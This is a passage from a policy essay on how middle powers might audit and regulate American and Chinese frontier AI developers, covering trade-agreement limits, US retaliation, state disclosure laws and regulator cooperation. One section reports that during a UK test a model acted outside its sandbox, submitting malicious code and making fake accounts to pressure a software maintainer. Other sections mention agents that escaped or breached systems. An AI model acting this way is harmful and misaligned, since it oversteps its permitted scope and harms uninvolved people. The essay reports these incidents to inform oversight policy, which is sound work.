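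Iradukunda argues that developers cannot limit the Code of Practice's safety measures to Europe, because the measures apply to the model itself, and that the Code therefore sets a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it. Christoph's view is closer to this than it seems, because it makes an exception for frontier models. Rules on reducing these models' risks may eventually require changes to the models themselves, and Europe could influence their design if it spelled out the requirements early enough.

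Some companies have changed a product in only one country, while others have changed it everywhere. DeepSeek gave Italians warnings that other users did not get, and Apple removed an encryption feature only in Britain, but X restricted Grok's image editing for everyone. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 is a separate system that checks requests, so the company could presumably have switched it off in countries that had not asked for it. Instead, it announced one set of safeguards for users worldwide. A developer that can vary its product by country may still find it simpler to offer the same one everywhere.

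A developer can easily limit audits and incident reports to the countries that demand them, for example by sending a report to South Korea but not to Brazil, so it gives up less by agreeing to them. Retraining a model to meet one country's demand is much more expensive, though it would also benefit countries that never made the demand.

### Leicht's case against using middle powers as a lever

Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the whole approach is a mistake. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he criticises campaigners who want to use middle powers to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI, including through market-access conditions. These conditions formally cover only what a company sells in one place, but he argues that they end up governing development because a developer cannot build a wholly separate product for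 each market. He agrees with Iradukunda on this point and sees it as a reason for Washington to fight back.

Part of Leicht's explanation is that Europe's data protection law spread because officials worked out the details while voters and political leaders paid little attention, and companies adapted before any opposition formed. Leaders now watch both AI and foreign technology rules closely, and once a rule becomes a real nuisance, a developer can get the US administration to take its side. If he is right, retaliation grows with the burden of the rule, and a middle power can credibly threaten to exclude a model only over minor rules.

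Leicht also thinks that trying does harm. A middle power has little leverage over the United States, and he sees no reason for it to use that leverage to make AI safer for the whole world when it has urgent needs of its own. In his view, campaigners who ask for this lose influence at home, and their opponents in the United States can dismiss safety rules as European imports. He wants campaigners to help middle powers prepare for AI-enabled crime and economic disruption instead.

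The best reply is that many of these demands serve the country that makes them. Australia would have wanted to hear about the Medicare breach sooner even if nobody else benefited. The defences Leicht recommends also depend on such information, because a health ministry can protect its systems better if it knows how an agent got into somebody else's. His argument is much stronger against a country that wants to slow American research than against one that wants an incident report.

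Leicht also doubts that the AI Act's transparency rules add much to California's SB 53. Later events count against this view. The Hugging Face breach triggered no mandatory report in California, while the European Commission has demanded that two developers list every containment failure. But the Commission has not yet evaluated a model or fined anyone under these rules, so Leicht's prediction that enforcement would fail once it became burdensome remains untested.

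In response to Leicht's critique, Schwab and colleagues concede that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that bind frontier laboratories. But they argue that these countries can still build practical mechanisms to support such agreements and close gaps in their own laws before anyone agrees on which capabilities to ban. Leicht accepts that middle powers might influence AI development again from a position of strength, but he thinks they can reach that position only by pursuing their own interests first.

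### What trade agreements forbid

Some middle powers have already promised in trade agreements not to make certain demands. The two most important agreements are the USMCA, which binds the United States, Canada and Mexico, and the CPTPP, whose members include Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and Vietnam, but not the United States.

| | USMCA | CPTPP |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Article 19.16 bars a government from demanding access to source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of sale or use | Article 14.17 has a similar ban for source code, but only for mass-market software, and not for software used in critical infrastructure |
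| Room for regulators | A regulator may demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against leaks | A government may require changes to the code so that it complies with the law |
| Local servers | Article 19.12 bars a government from requiring a company to use or locate computing facilities in the country | Article 14.13 has the same ban |
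| Exceptions for local servers | None in the article, though the treaty's general and security exceptions apply | Measures for a legitimate public policy objective that go no further than necessary |

Canada would break the USMCA's basic rule on source code if it made every American developer hand over its code before selling a model. The exception for specific investigations would probably protect a Canadian regulator's demand for the code of one model that had attacked a hospital. Whether the exception also covers a routine yearly audit would depend largely on how a panel read the words "inspection" and "examination".

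Neither agreement mentions model weights. A developer could argue that weights express an algorithm, which the USMCA defines as a sequence of steps for solving a problem. A regulator could answer that weights are numbers produced by training, not written as code. The issue does not arise in most audits, because testers can query a model, read its safety records and interview staff without access to the code or the weights.

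The bans on requiring local servers are a greater obstacle to the localisation mandates that some middle powers might want. Canada would have to rely on the USMCA's exceptions for matters such as human health, or on its broad exception for essential security. Under the CPTPP, Vietnam or Australia could defend a mandate as a necessary safety measure. The USMCA's financial services chapter has a more useful rule, which forbids a localisation mandate as long as financial regulators have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to the data abroad. A similar rule for AI could let developers keep their logs in California if they gave the regulator a working connection to them.

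Only governments can bring disputes under these digital chapters, so an American developer would have to persuade the US government to act for it. The US government cannot use the CPTPP, but it has other agreements, including a 2019 digital trade agreement with Japan whose rules on source code and local servers closely follow the USMCA's. Both the USMCA and the CPTPP exempt government procurement from their digital chapters. A health ministry may therefore insist on seeing the source code of a model it buys, so strict conditions are safest in procurement.

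The United States has not always defended these clauses. In October 2023 the Biden administration stopped supporting similar rules in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies.

### Digital terms in the trade deals of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration returned to the subject in its tariff negotiations. The resulting promises are usually shorter and vaguer than the old treaty clauses. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU and the United States agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU promised not to introduce network usage fees, which would make large internet companies pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. The statement did not mention the AI Act.

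South Korea went further that November, agreeing that American companies would not suffer discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" under its laws on digital services. That commitment could affect the AI Basic Act, since no Korean model has yet reached the threshold for the act's heaviest safety duty. Korea can answer a charge of discrimination by saying that the threshold is the same for everyone, but the United States would not have to win that argument in court before raising a tariff.

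Malaysia signed a more specific agreement in October 2025, promising not to require American companies to give access to their technology or source code as a condition of doing business in the country. Indonesia accepted comparable digital terms in an agreement signed in February 2026. The next day, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of the new tariffs did not authorise them. Countries had made these promises largely to lower the tariffs, so the ruling gave them less reason to honour the agreements.

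### Retaliation

Canada's digital services tax shows how fast a threat can work. The tax would have taken 3 percent of the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada withdrew it two days later.

Canada's budget watchdog had expected the tax to raise about C$7.2 billion over five years, or C$1.4 billion a year. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, so even a modest tariff could cost far more than that. Canada therefore did not meet the state's condition, because it gained too little from the tax to withstand the retaliation. Giving in also earned it little goodwill. Trump raised tariffs on some Canadian goods that August and broke off the talks again in October over a television advertisement.

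Brazil held out against American pressure in 2025. In July the United States raised its tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50 percent. Trump's order cited the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and Brazilian court orders to American social media companies. The Treasury imposed sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who had blocked X the year before. Brazil's courts convicted Bolsonaro anyway, and by the end of the year the United States had removed the tariffs from coffee and beef and lifted the sanctions on Moraes. Some retaliation also hurts the country that imposes it, as the coffee tariffs hurt American coffee drinkers.

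The United States has responded to EU digital rules with threats and a few personal penalties. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose new tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries with digital taxes or regulations. That December, US trade officials named European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, that might face restrictions in retaliation for EU digital rules. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the bloc's rules for online platforms. These disputes show that Washington is willing to retaliate over digital rules, but none concerned a safety audit of an AI model, so they don't show how it would respond to one.

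The Supreme Court's ruling took away one quick way of imposing tariffs, but a president can still use section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 after an investigation of unfair practices. According to Brookings, Washington could also respond to middle powers that cooperated on AI by attaching conditions to licences for advanced chips, tightening the terms on which foreigners use American cloud services, or pressing its military allies not to take part. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to 35 countries warning them against joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter.

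A chip restriction would be especially damaging because, besides its direct harm, it would leave a country with less computing power to run a substitute for the model it had excluded. But the dependence is mutual, since American chip companies need European lithography machines, Korean memory and Japanese materials. Brookings advises middle powers not to use these supplies as a weapon, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It sees the mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides.

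## Cooperation with the developer's home state and among middle powers

The United States can get most of what a middle power wants from an American developer without threatening to exclude it from the market. Its officials can subpoena records and search offices, and in June 2026 they got two of Anthropic's models turned off worldwide. A middle power could ask the home state to share information it has compelled a developer to produce. This works only if the home state has a law requiring the developer to produce the information and its officials are free to send it abroad. Several American states have passed laws requiring developers to produce information, but gave little thought to foreign governments when they did.

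### What American states collect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which are the hardest models for middle powers to regulate.

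A foreign government can read the published frameworks, but it has no right to the incident reports or the summaries. The law exempts both from public records requests. It lets the office share incident reports with the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of incidents, but the summary will be anonymous and aggregated, so Australia could not tell from it whether one of the incidents had happened at Medicare.

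New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which are closer to what a middle power wants. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. It is unclear whether officials in either state could send a confidential report or audit to a foreign regulator.

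A middle power could require developers, as a condition of selling in its market, to send it a copy of whatever they file in California, New York or Illinois. It would then not have to wait for American officials to forward the reports. Complying would take almost no extra work because the developer has already written the document. But the copies would cover only what American law defines as an incident, and the Hugging Face breach fell outside California's definition.

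California could also agree to share reports directly with a foreign regulator. The US Constitution forbids states to make compacts with foreign powers without the consent of Congress, but California has tested that limit by linking its carbon market with Quebec's. The federal government sued in 2019, and a federal judge upheld the arrangement in 2020. The federal government would probably object more strongly to an agreement to share reports on the weaknesses of frontier models.

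### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

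The accord has since gained deadlines. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The president's AI task force has also said developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

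These are promises to the White House, so a foreign government will see an audit only if the company or the administration shares it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. That would create a federal collection of audits and incident reports, which the administration could share with allies or withhold. Legal force could also make foreign demands harder to defend, since a developer could tell a Canadian regulator that an auditor had already checked the same controls.

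### What exists for China

Chinese developers already answer to a government that can compel them. Public chatbot services must pass a security assessment and register with the Chinese authorities before launch, and companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, in some cases within an hour. No known arrangement passes these filings on to safety regulators abroad, and the companies cannot freely hand evidence to foreign authorities.

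China offers other countries a place to discuss AI. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, according to Brookings. Joining may hurt a country's relations with the United States, because Brookings identifies the organisation as the main target of the draft State Department letter warning countries against "duplicative initiatives". It is unclear whether members will learn anything about the failures of Chinese models.

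A middle power can test open-weight Chinese models without Beijing's cooperation. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, downloaded DeepSeek's weights and evaluated the models on its own servers. A Korean or Brazilian institute with enough chips could do the same.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has come closer than any other middle power to a working system for auditing models before release. Since the government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023, leading developers have let its staff test many new models early, but the institute has no legal power to require this, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, calls the arrangement "a system of patronage".

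The institute has tested several of the most capable models of 2026. In April it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments asked to learn from the institute's methods, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The institute also found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours, Constantin reports.

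UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 shows what an auditor with privileged access can learn, and how an audit can go wrong. The testers asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the testers saw abilities that the company blocks in its generally released models. The model also had internet access, which was standard for the institute's hacking tests at the time.

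In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model tried to attack a software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm, and the institute has since tightened its test environment. The institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour on 23 October, so outsiders can compare the auditor's account with the developer's.

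If a developer refuses a test, the institute can only use the model as an ordinary customer after its release. It could not do even that with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September to approved partners only. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that it was the first Anthropic model the institute had not tested before release, although similar American bodies had access.

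Later that month, Stan (2026) explained in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy covered every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The administration had dropped the request by 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which matches the time since Politico had revealed the request. The gap was 40 days when measured from the release of Mythos 5.1.

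### Whether regulation would end the access

Some British officials fear that the institute would lose this access if a new regulator were created, but the events of September suggest that the US government is a bigger threat to it. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models.

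A legal right to test would not have solved this problem. Anthropic would have faced a British order to allow testing and an American request to refuse it, and would very probably have followed the American request. A British law would help most against a developer that refused for its own reasons.

The fear still has some basis, because developers cooperate partly for their own benefit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, which gives developers a chance to fix them. A company would be less willing to reveal faults to a body that could fine it. The government also has jobs to consider, since the assurance industry that has grown up around the institute employs more than 12,500 people, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

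Separating the testers from the regulator would reduce the risk. In their 2024 proposal for a British frontier AI law, Caputo and colleagues recommended making the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. A separate regulator could then impose fines. Parliament would have to specify which findings the testers must pass on to the regulator, or companies would assume it sees everything.

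### How securities regulators share evidence

Financial regulators faced a similar problem when fraud began to cross borders. In 2002 their international organisation, IOSCO, drew up a memorandum under which they collect evidence for one another. More than a hundred authorities have signed it, and requests for evidence grew from a few dozen in 2003 to thousands a year.

Suppose the Korean financial regulator suspects that someone used a New York broker to trade on inside information. It writes to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and sets out the facts, the Korean law the trader may have broken and the records it wants. The SEC obtains the records, with a subpoena if necessary, and sends them to Seoul. The Korean regulator can use them in a civil or administrative case but must otherwise keep them confidential.

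A cooperation agreement between regulators avoids two obstacles that a safety regulator faces under a mutual legal assistance treaty. A Korean regulator, for example, needs no criminal case, and the conduct need not be illegal in the United States. In 1988, Congress gave the SEC power to investigate for a foreign regulator even when nobody has broken American law. Signatories can still refuse a request that would harm the public interest or essential national interests.

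The memorandum is not legally binding. It works largely because IOSCO checks that each applicant has the legal power to obtain and share records before letting it sign. Some countries had to change their secrecy laws to join.

| Stage | Under the IOSCO memorandum | What an AI version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | IOSCO checks the applicant's legal powers | A regulator in the home state that can compel developers |
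| Asking | The regulator describes the facts, the law and the records it wants | A shared definition of an incident, and a way to identify the exact model version |
| Collecting | The regulator that receives the request uses its own powers | A law that lets it do so for a foreign safety regulator |
| Using the evidence | The regulator that asked may use it for agreed purposes and must protect it | Secure handling of trade secrets and unfixed software flaws |
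| Warning others | Signatories make reasonable efforts to pass on useful information without a request | A prompt warning to any country whose systems an agent has entered |

The greatest obstacle to an AI version is that the United States has no federal AI regulator to do what the SEC does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement and cannot subpoena developers. If Congress created such a regulator, it would receive far more requests than it sent, because so many developers are American. It would still benefit, since some of the evidence about an escaped agent is on the victim's computers. After the Medicare breach, for example, an American investigator would have wanted the Australian portal's logs.

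China's experience with IOSCO is a reason for caution. Its securities regulator signed the memorandum in 2007, but American inspectors did not get full access to Chinese auditors until 2022. IOSCO added an enhanced memorandum in 2016 that covers auditors' working papers, but far fewer regulators have joined it. An AI memorandum would also provide only evidence, and would not let a Korean official inspect a laboratory in California or order a model shut down.

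### The Oxford proposal for mutual assurance

Regulators could also share their conclusions before anything goes wrong. Caputo and colleagues propose a system in which evaluators and regulators in different countries give one another assurances about safety. For example, American authorities would assess a model built in the United States and tell Britain whether it was safe to use. Britain would act for itself only in an emergency. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that no state can create such a system alone.

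An assurance that a model passed is hard to judge without further details. The British institute would want to know which version the Americans tested, whether the safeguards were on and which tests the model failed. It would also want to repeat some of the tests. Shared software would help, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing program.

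Aviation regulators have relied on one another's safety work for decades, and the Boeing 737 Max shows how that can fail. Two crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, and investigations found that the American regulator had left much of the safety checking to Boeing. China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the EU's regulator carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again. AI regulators would need similar freedom to stop relying on another regulator's assurances, and enough technical staff to know when they should.

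The proposal also includes free evaluations and safety certificates for developers of open-weight models. A regulator has little leverage over a company that gives its model away, but the company might want a certificate to reassure hospitals and banks. This could appeal to Chinese developers that want foreign business customers, if Beijing allowed them to take part.

### Common conditions and a shared evaluator

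Middle powers can also cooperate without the home state. The simplest step would be to adopt a common incident form and deadline, so that a developer could send the same report to every participating country. Compliance would then take little work, and no country would have to negotiate its own version. Participating countries would also have to agree to share reports with any country that an incident affects, because a developer may know only some of the victims.

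Few countries could assemble an AI testing team like Britain's, so a group of them might jointly fund one evaluator to audit models. The members would then have to decide who sees the results. A report on how a model breaks into hospital software would help members protect their hospitals, but their intelligence agencies might also want to exploit it. A developer that trusts British testers might therefore refuse to work with a team that reports to a dozen governments.

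Countries could instead keep their own auditors and recognise one another's audits. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation service certify private audit firms that meet requirements the institute helps set. If Canada and Japan accepted audits from these firms, a developer could satisfy all three countries with one audit. Each country would still have to check that the others did not certify lenient firms to attract business.

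### The international network and the Paris Call

Government testers already compare methods and run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members include Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Chatham House describes it as a loose network for sharing information about AI risks, not designed for political action, and describes the United States as a member on paper. Membership does not oblige a government to share a model, forward an incident report or accept another member's findings.

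Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November 2026 (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

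The promise to share alerts is close to what Australia needed in the summer of 2026, but the Call sets no deadline, so a company could be as slow as OpenAI was over the Medicare breach without clearly breaking the promise. A government could make the promise more useful by copying it into procurement contracts, with a deadline and a penalty.

### Chip-making equipment and energy as leverage

Some middle powers supply things that AI developers cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Governments and the think tanks that advise them disagree more about how to use these positions than about their value.

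*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie article, favours acquiring this kind of leverage. It sorts possible futures by the speed of progress and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the motive and the means to restrict access. A country's best protection may then be a place in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut it off. The article finds such positions valuable in almost every future it considers.

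Brookings rejects using these positions as pressure, but a Chatham House paper on sovereign AI suggests that countries could trade their specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. A government could ask for access for its testers in the same agreement.

Threatening to cut off exports would be a clumsy way to enforce a safety rule. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports until OpenAI accepted an audit, the chipmakers that buy the machines, many of them in Taiwan and South Korea, would suffer first. OpenAI would keep the chips it already had, and a shortage might take a year or more to affect it. The United States could also respond with its own export controls, which Brookings says reach some equipment made abroad with American technology. Few developers would believe that the Dutch government would stop exports over an overdue incident report, though they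 might believe it if the United States had already cut off the whole of Europe.

A government can use energy supply as leverage most effectively before a data centre is built. A country with spare electricity, such as Canada, could offer a grid connection on condition that the developer admits government testers. The developer may then choose another country. Once the data centre is running, cutting off its power would also hurt local users.

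### Why members may defect

A joint position lasts only while each member prefers it to a separate deal. In the earlier hypothetical, the group needed at least four governments to break even, so the threat would have ended if two of five had left.

Washington and the developers can offer middle powers attractive deals. According to Winter-Levy, Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the US government cut off all foreign users in June. A government that wants to keep such access has good reason not to join a campaign for compulsory audits. The Chatham House paper on sovereign AI argues that deliberate alignment with the United States or China is the most coherent strategy for many middle powers.

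According to Brookings, a coalition might also break up because Japan and South Korea distrust each other over technology transfer and EU countries compete to host computing centres. Japan and South Korea both joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, before the EU did. Brookings concludes that countries fall back on Washington's projects when they have not built their own.

Its remedy is to give members more to lose by leaving. Members would commit a fixed share of public purchasing to one another's suppliers, and only those that kept contributing would have access to shared computing power and models. EU public bodies alone buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Large decisions would need a supermajority, so that no single member could block them. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had binding orders from launch customers, with Gaia-X, a European cloud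 project that spent years on standards and produced no serious competitor to the American companies.

Brookings designed this scheme for building industrial AI. Free riding is harder to prevent with audits, because if an audit leads a developer to make its model safer everywhere, countries that stayed out benefit too. But members can keep incident reports to themselves, which gives outsiders a reason to join. A group that shares incident reports is therefore likely to last longer than one that demands changes to models.

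The three institutions differ partly because they expect different things of a coalition. Brookings favors a small group with money and contracts at stake. Carnegie argues that the right strategy depends on each country's place in the supply chain, which suggests that South Korea and Kenya may not want the same agreement. Chatham House is more hopeful about a broad effort. Its paper *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes growing recognition among middle powers that they need to cooperate, and calls for Britain to help.

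Chatham House has been less hopeful about agreements that include the superpowers. In March, Chatham House (2026) called international coordination on AI close to impossible for now and urged governments to prepare for a crisis that might change minds. Its later paper, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), says that Britain can use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Middle powers could agree on an incident-reporting form, emergency contacts and rules for sharing logs before such a crisis, without waiting for either superpower.
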